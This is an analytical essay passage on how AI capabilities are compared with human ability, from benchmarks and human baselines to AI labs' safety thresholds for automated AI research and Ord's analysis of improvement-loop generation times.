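The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from 41 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works out the tests' relative difficulty from AI models that took more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 40% on a harder one, while model B scores 90% on the harder test and 30% on an even harder one. B ranks above A although they took only one test in common, and a third model can be compared with both if it took any of these tests.

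In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, up from 169, according to that month's *Epoch Brief* from Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it. The scores have no human reference point. Epoch AI explains that a score means nothing by itself and is useful only for comparing models. The scale is supposed to be linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but the equal steps depend on the statistical model, as with IQ.

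*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to add the missing reference points by using published human baselines to place several levels of human expertise on Epoch's scale. This is difficult because people and AI models find different tests hard. Most people do well at abstract visual puzzles and badly at graduate-level science questions, while many AI models have had the opposite profile. A single scale has to rank the puzzles as either easier or harder than the science questions, so it misrepresents either most people or those models.

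Models also differ from each other in this way, though less. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index, a record at the time, but 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The index is therefore good evidence that AI models are improving overall, but it can't show whether they perform better or worse than people.

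### Maintainers and employers as judges

Another approach is to ask people whether they would accept an AI's work. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to test whether the maintainer of a software project, the person who approves changes, would merge an AI's code. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November.

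Maintainers also reject some human programmers' changes, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that the model is halfway to the human level. The gap depends on what share of human changes maintainers would merge under the same standard. If they would merge 60%, the model is about 11 points behind, and if they would merge 40%, it is about 9 points ahead.

Judging code by whether maintainers would accept it is more informative than checking whether it runs, even without a human score. Many coding tests mark a change as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks, but code can pass them and still be badly written or hard to maintain. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed one such test, SWE-bench, for reasons including code quality and breaches of a project's conventions. If a model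 scored 80% on the automatic test, a maintainer might accept only 40% of its work.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison using its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation and judged them by the standard it expects of employees. None met it, including the two at the top of the capabilities index. Epoch AI is one small employer with its own expectations, but the result shows that a model can get the top score on tests and still fall short of an ordinary professional standard.

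### Why worn-out tests make a gap look closed

Tests become less useful as models improve and the questions become public. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects, was once a standard measure of AI coding. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it no longer trusted the test, according to Epoch AI's page about it. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

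These two faults distort scores in opposite directions. Suppose ten of a test's 100 problems have faulty checks that nobody can pass honestly. A skilled programmer solves the other 90. A model can solve 60 of those 90 by itself and has memorised the answers to another 20, so it scores 80. The gap appears to be ten points, but it would be about 30 on problems the model had never seen. A better model that could solve 75 of the 90 by itself might score only a few points higher, so half of the 30-point gap could close with little change in the test score.

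Easy questions have a similar effect even if no model was trained on the answers. If people and machines both score 98%, the test can't tell them apart, although one group might do much better on harder problems. A tie at the top of an old test is therefore weak evidence of equal ability. Testers usually respond with a harder test, which is partly why machines' scores seem to fall whenever a new one is introduced. The lower scores don't mean that the machines have become worse, and the gap on the old test may not have been real.

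### How good the human baselines are

Human scores can be as unreliable as the machine scores they are compared with. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in AI evaluations. It concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm claims about differences between people and machines, including claims that a model is "superhuman".

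The problem is largest for the most able people. The OECD, which bases its AI capability scales on human abilities, acknowledges that adequate tests for the advanced levels are often lacking. Experts are few and expensive, and a difficult task can occupy one for weeks. The problems with METR's long tasks and ForecastBench's old predictions have the same cause. So human baselines tend to become less reliable as machines approach the highest levels of human ability, where they matter most to the argument for an intelligence explosion.

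The OECD defends using human abilities as a standard because they change slowly, so a scale based on them stays stable until AI surpasses the whole human range. But a baseline from 2024 may already understate the performance of professionals who have since begun to work with AI.

### Problems that no human had solved

In June 2026, the best mathematicians still outperformed AI on a demanding new test. The best model scored six out of ten on previously unseen problems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Four months later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

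In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, with versions for Lean. The question had been open since the late 1970s and concerns which algebraic quantities a computer can calculate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the help of AI, appeared the same month. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the VP ≠ VNP proofs on his blog, and wrote after that week's results that he felt "for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP, an even more famous conjecture, was not far away.

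The only human baseline for such a problem is that everyone who had tried it had failed. On these problems, AI has done better than the best individual and the whole research community had up to that date. Experts had worked on them for decades, so this is strong evidence that AI has passed the top of the human range at some kinds of proof.

An AI's proof of an open conjecture is weaker evidence about mathematics as a whole. Suppose an AI system attempts 200 open conjectures and proves three. People have proved none of the 200, because a conjecture is no longer open once someone proves it. This comparison leaves out every problem that people had already solved. To estimate the overall gap, one would need to know how often the AI fails and how it does on problems that people find hard but can solve. People also chose the conjectures and judged them worth proving.

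Other tests, by contrast, use tasks that people can already do. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's abstract puzzles, puts the test-taker into small games without instructions, and its designers chose games that people can work out. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, and uses the freelancers' work as the standard. Because people get full marks on these tests more or less by design, the tests are good at finding what machines still can't do. They can't reveal tasks at which machines have overtaken people, which is all that a list of open conjectures can reveal.

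### Checkable and open-ended work

A computer can check a proof in Lean or test code by running it, so developers can train AI on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. This is harder when success is difficult to define or takes a long time to appear, as with choosing a research direction. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

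METR's November update provides some support, because it added tasks that call for judgement and the models did worse on these than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

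Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar case using data that OpenAI and Google published on AI's performance on their internal work. He compared the data with time horizons that others had estimated by converting scores on Epoch's index. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. This is a serious warning against treating test results as a measure of real work. But the estimates were extrapolations, not METR measurements, so part of the difference may come from the conversion.

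Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-verify tasks. In one test, experts and AI models score more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continued, AI would match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a test of realistic legal work, the best OpenAI model completed none of the tasks in March 2026 and about 16% in November.

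Some of Todd's other examples are weaker evidence of how AI compares with people. Ratings of creative writing on the website Text Arena have risen steadily, but they compare AI models with each other. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI-written text to passages by famous authors more than half the time, but the quiz tested which short passages readers liked, not whether an AI could write a good novel. Todd also cites AI-written books, which by his figures bring in about 10% of book revenue, but sales measure demand more than quality.

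The two sides can agree on more than their language suggests, because a gap may grow when measured as a difference but stay the same when measured as a ratio. Suppose AI can do checkable tasks that take people 40 hours and open-ended tasks that take them 24 minutes, and that both horizons grow tenfold each year. After one year, the difference between the horizons has grown from 39.6 hours to 396 hours, but the longer one is still 100 times the shorter.

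| Year | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Difference | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 0.4 hours | 39.6 hours | 2 years |
| 1 | 400 hours | 4 hours | 396 hours | 2 years |
| 2 | 4,000 hours | 40 hours | 3,960 hours | 2 years |

The difference grows a hundredfold in two years, so it is reasonable to call it a growing chasm. Yet open-ended work always stays exactly two years behind, as Todd would expect. The important disagreement is about the lag. If the horizon for open-ended tasks only tripled each year, the lag would grow by about half a year every year, and machines could become extraordinarily good at checkable work long before they caught up with people at other work.

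The evidence on the lag is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends across different kinds of tasks, although the horizons were far apart, which supports Todd's view. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, which is evidence for a widening lag. But four months at one company is a short record, and most tests of open-ended work are too new to have a long one.

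### What the measures show together

| Measure | Human comparator | Recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus contest | A team of ten professional forecasters | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points, not statistically significant |
| ForecastBench | Superforecasters, extrapolated from 2024 | Several AI systems statistically level |
| METR's time horizon | The working time of skilled newcomers | About one working week |
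| Epoch Capabilities Index | None | A record of 174 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A maintainer's standard for accepting code | 49.1% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | The standard for its own employees | None of six models met it |
| Open conjectures | Everyone who had tried to prove them | Several proved by AI |

These results can't be combined into a single measure of the gap between AI and people. The human comparison ranges from none at all to the whole field of mathematics, and an average would mostly reflect which tests someone chose to include. An AI can prove a theorem that nobody else could and still fail to meet an employer's ordinary standard.

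The measures support a weaker form of the closing-gap assumption, that machines are catching up with people at more and more kinds of work. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were independent. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that testers design their tests around what current models can do. An acceleration that appeared in both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon in 2024 may therefore have come from a shared fault in measurement. The forecasting contests and the mathematical proofs are stronger evidence, because events and proof checkers decide the results.

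They are also the areas where machines have matched or overtaken people. People keep their clearest lead where success depends on somebody's judgement of what good work is. AI research includes both kinds of work.

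## Research ability as a replacement benchmark

People who worry about an intelligence explosion increasingly ask whether AI can do an AI researcher's work, rather than whether it is as intelligent as a human. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Research ability is a better benchmark than general intelligence for what would trigger an explosion, but it is still a human benchmark. The humans used for comparison range from an intern to a whole laboratory.

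### The companies' thresholds

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks describing the precautions they plan to take once a model reaches a given level of ability. In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research that either of two developments would meet. The first is that Anthropic's models could take over the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those people cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise predict, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

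Anthropic's first comparator was much more junior. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the 2024 wording, "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote the whole policy and made its entire staff the comparator. This is closer to what a trigger requires, since progress could still be limited by senior researchers after an AI had replaced every junior one. Making the change just as models approached the old comparator does look like moving the goalposts, however. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

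OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, either by acting as a superhuman research scientist or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and even during development for a Critical one.

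In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). The rating may rest on newer wording, because OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the company for making these judgements itself. Outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but nobody outside OpenAI evaluated it for self-improvement. The essay also says that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from a machine that is superhuman at a few narrow tasks.

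The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise uses both staff and past progress as benchmarks. A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. "Any team" presumably means every such team, since otherwise the easiest team to replace would set the benchmark.

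### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides the automation of research into stages. At the *superhuman coder* stage, a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The *superhuman AI researcher* does the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

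In its December 2025 forecasting model, the group replaced the first milestone with an *automated coder*, which can take over from a project's entire coding staff. It also defined a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Like Chalmers's definition of AI++, this only makes sense on a scale that measures the size of differences in ability.

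| Threshold or milestone | What AI has to do | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Automate the job | An entry-level remote researcher |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Substitute for them at competitive cost | Its entire research staff |
| Anthropic, 2026 (alternative) | Double the speed of progress | The fastest past progress without much help from AI |
| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as an assistant would | A mid-career research engineer |
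| OpenAI, Critical | Surpass them | Research scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical (alternative) | Make progress five times as fast | The pace of 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Automate the work at similar cost | Any Google team that works on improving AI |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Make progress substantially faster | Historical rates of progress |
| AI Futures, superhuman coder | Code 30 times as fast, in 30 times the numbers | The best engineer, and the number of engineers |
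| AI Futures, superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole job faster and cheaply | The best human AI researcher |

The speed thresholds of "two times" and "five times" are further apart than they sound. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years of growth into one, so effective computing power grows 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

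Research therefore has to go three times as fast for overall progress to double. If λ, the measure of how well researchers work in parallel, is 0.6, this takes about six times as much research labour. On the same assumptions, for progress to go five times as fast, research has to go nine times as fast, which takes about 39 times the labour. An AI could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold long before it passed OpenAI's.

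### How much AI speeds up research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. Researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they had more computing power too.

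For the first figure, OpenAI measured running time, not output, so an agent that spends eight hours on a mistake still adds a full workday to the total. Kahn (2026), however, described the figure in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* as "three days of research output" for each human day.

If an agent-workday were worth as much as a researcher's, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human research labour. With λ at 0.6, its algorithms would improve 2.3 times as fast, and with the growth rates in Anthropic's example, overall progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. If an agent-workday were worth a tenth of a researcher's, overall progress would be about 9% faster. OpenAI doesn't give an overall speed-up, and it expects progress to rise by less than its usage figures.

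OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents' success rates rose between January and July, but more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The definition allows for these interventions because the system works under human direction. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Kahn explains that such a system could set its own research questions and would need less supervision.

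OpenAI also cites the impression of many of its staff that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks and could use AI on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to measure output directly.

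### Tests against human research engineers

METR's RE-Bench, from late 2024, tests people and AI agents on the same seven research-engineering problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. The human baseline comes from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. When both had two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high.

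OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests the ability to reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers from scratch. On a subset of the papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 27%. The models tested are now several generations old. GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a week, so the experts' lead at eight hours has probably gone. But both tests supply the problem and a way to score the solution, so they don't measure the part of research that people find hardest to judge.

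### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were in academia, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers invited 182 people, whom they found through publications, workshops and recommendations. The group is too small and self-selected to establish what most AI researchers believe. The interviews are more useful for learning why informed people disagree.

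Twenty participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but in 16 interviews participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power or data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would remove. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail. Sceptics said companies dependent on investors have an incentive to exaggerate.

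Some of the agreement may come from a loose definition. Field and colleagues defined automated research systems for participants as those able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. They adapted this from a much stricter definition, which required AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company. A good coding assistant meets the first definition but falls far short of the second, so two people could both expect "automation" and have very different systems in mind.

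In 15 interviews, participants separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI could generate plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell which were good. A doctoral student pointed out that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, so a model that learns what is typical will tend to miss the exceptions. Human experts with decades of experience also find the exceptions hard to recognize.

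One company researcher proposed a 40-hour time horizon as a milestone and guessed that it was five doublings away. The researcher assumed four months per doubling, which meant AI would reach the milestone in spring 2027. METR's update put GPT-6 Astra at about that level in November 2026, roughly half a year early. Yet OpenAI's researchers still set the company's priorities and decided which results to pursue, so reaching the milestone did not mean that AI had taken over research. Another participant had warned of this problem, saying that the more concrete thresholds are, "the more decoupled" they become from the risk of an explosion.

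### Two forecasts

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

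Patel's 2028 date is for AI measured against the best individuals in one profession, while Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, when no work still needs people. Someone could consistently accept both, so the gap between the dates doesn't measure how much Patel and Erdil disagree. They come closer to answering the same question when they discuss experts in every field. But Erdil's 20% covers only AI that arrives through an explosion and before 2029, so Erdil should give Patel's 2030 prediction a probability of at least 20%.

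AI's rapid progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. How far that progress carries over to AI research depends on how much of the research is as easy to check as a proof.

### Old objections to the new benchmark

Limiting the benchmark to AI research removes the need to weigh skill in poetry against skill in medicine, but researchers still differ in skill. Anthropic and Google avoid choosing a typical researcher by using whole staffs or teams, but staffs change. If a laboratory lost its best researchers, a model could become able to replace everyone who remained without having improved. The same model might also pass the threshold at a weak laboratory and fail it at a strong one.

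Researchers also use AI already, so the benchmark would rise as AI improves. OpenAI deals with this by comparing its researchers with themselves in 2024, and Anthropic by using past progress to which AI contributed little. Both choices fix the benchmark in the past, but nobody can test how researchers in 2024 would have handled today's research problems. Experiments in which people temporarily work without AI are a partial substitute, but they are becoming harder to run. When METR repeated its study of programmers, many withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones where AI helped most.

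Thresholds based on the speed of progress have an advantage for work that is hard to score. Nobody has to grade a researcher's choice of problem if good choices show up as faster progress. But it is hard to know how fast progress would have been otherwise. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as achieving in one year what would normally take two. This definition still depends on a scale, because someone has to predict where two normal years would have led. Suppose a measure of ability rose from 1 to 3 last year. A forecaster who expects it to add 2 each year predicts 7 after two more years, while one who expects it to triple each year predicts 27. If the measure reaches 10 after one more year, progress has more than doubled for the first forecaster and barely changed for the second.

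Even with an agreed forecast, faster progress could come from more chips or staff. Anthropic's requirement that automation plausibly explain the doubling is sensible, but applying it takes judgement, and companies have a commercial interest in the result.

### The time around the loop

Ord suggests tracking the process of improvement as well as the machines. The generation time is the length of one improvement loop, in which an AI system helps to build a better successor. It can be measured in days or months without testing people. Generation times vary widely. Developing a successor to the technology that prints today's most advanced chips might take decades, finding a better way to train a model takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds.

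Ord proves that for a process made up of such loops, ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and Aₙ grows without limit

Here Tₙ is the time loop n takes, and Aₙ is the system's ability after it. Suppose the first loop takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many loops then fit into 24 months, so ability becomes infinite even if each loop adds only one point.

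Now suppose that every loop takes six months, but that ability doubles in the first loop, quadruples in the second, and rises 16-fold in the third and 256-fold in the fourth. After two years, ability is 32,768 times its starting value, and its doubling time has fallen from six months to about three weeks. It still never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of six-month loops fit before any date. A falling doubling time shows that growth is accelerating, but a singularity requires the time per loop to shrink towards zero fast enough.

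Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. More plausibly, growth speeds up while automation shortens generation times, continues at a fast exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for initial model training and later training on tasks with checkable answers.

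Measuring generation time removes the need for a human comparator, but it still requires judgement. A laboratory that replaced one large yearly update with twelve small monthly ones would cut its generation time without improving any faster, so observers also need to know how much each loop adds. Several loops can also run at once. After OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August 2026, the computing power it allocated to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Someone timing only Astra's loop could have mistaken this shift for a slowdown across the whole laboratory.

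Ord's warning that a limited record can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion also applies to generation times. Two laboratories could have identical records after 22.5 months, having completed four loops in 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the first keeps halving its generation time, it could in principle complete infinitely many loops by month 24, while the second will complete only one more by then if it can't get below 1.5 months. A third laboratory, whose loops have always taken a year, might begin to shorten them just after the measurements end.

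Small errors also matter. If loop n takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit and a singularity is impossible. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, at about a century. The tenth loop takes 36.5 days in the first case and 35.7 in the second, a difference probably too small to detect in real measurements.

Measurements can still help us estimate how likely an explosion is. If doubling a system's ability more than doubled its rate of improvement, Ord would count that as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also look at how quickly and how far the generation time could fall. Engineers can estimate some limits on generation time in advance. For example, if a laboratory needed at least a month to train and test a successor, it could complete at most twelve generations a year, however capable its AI researchers became.
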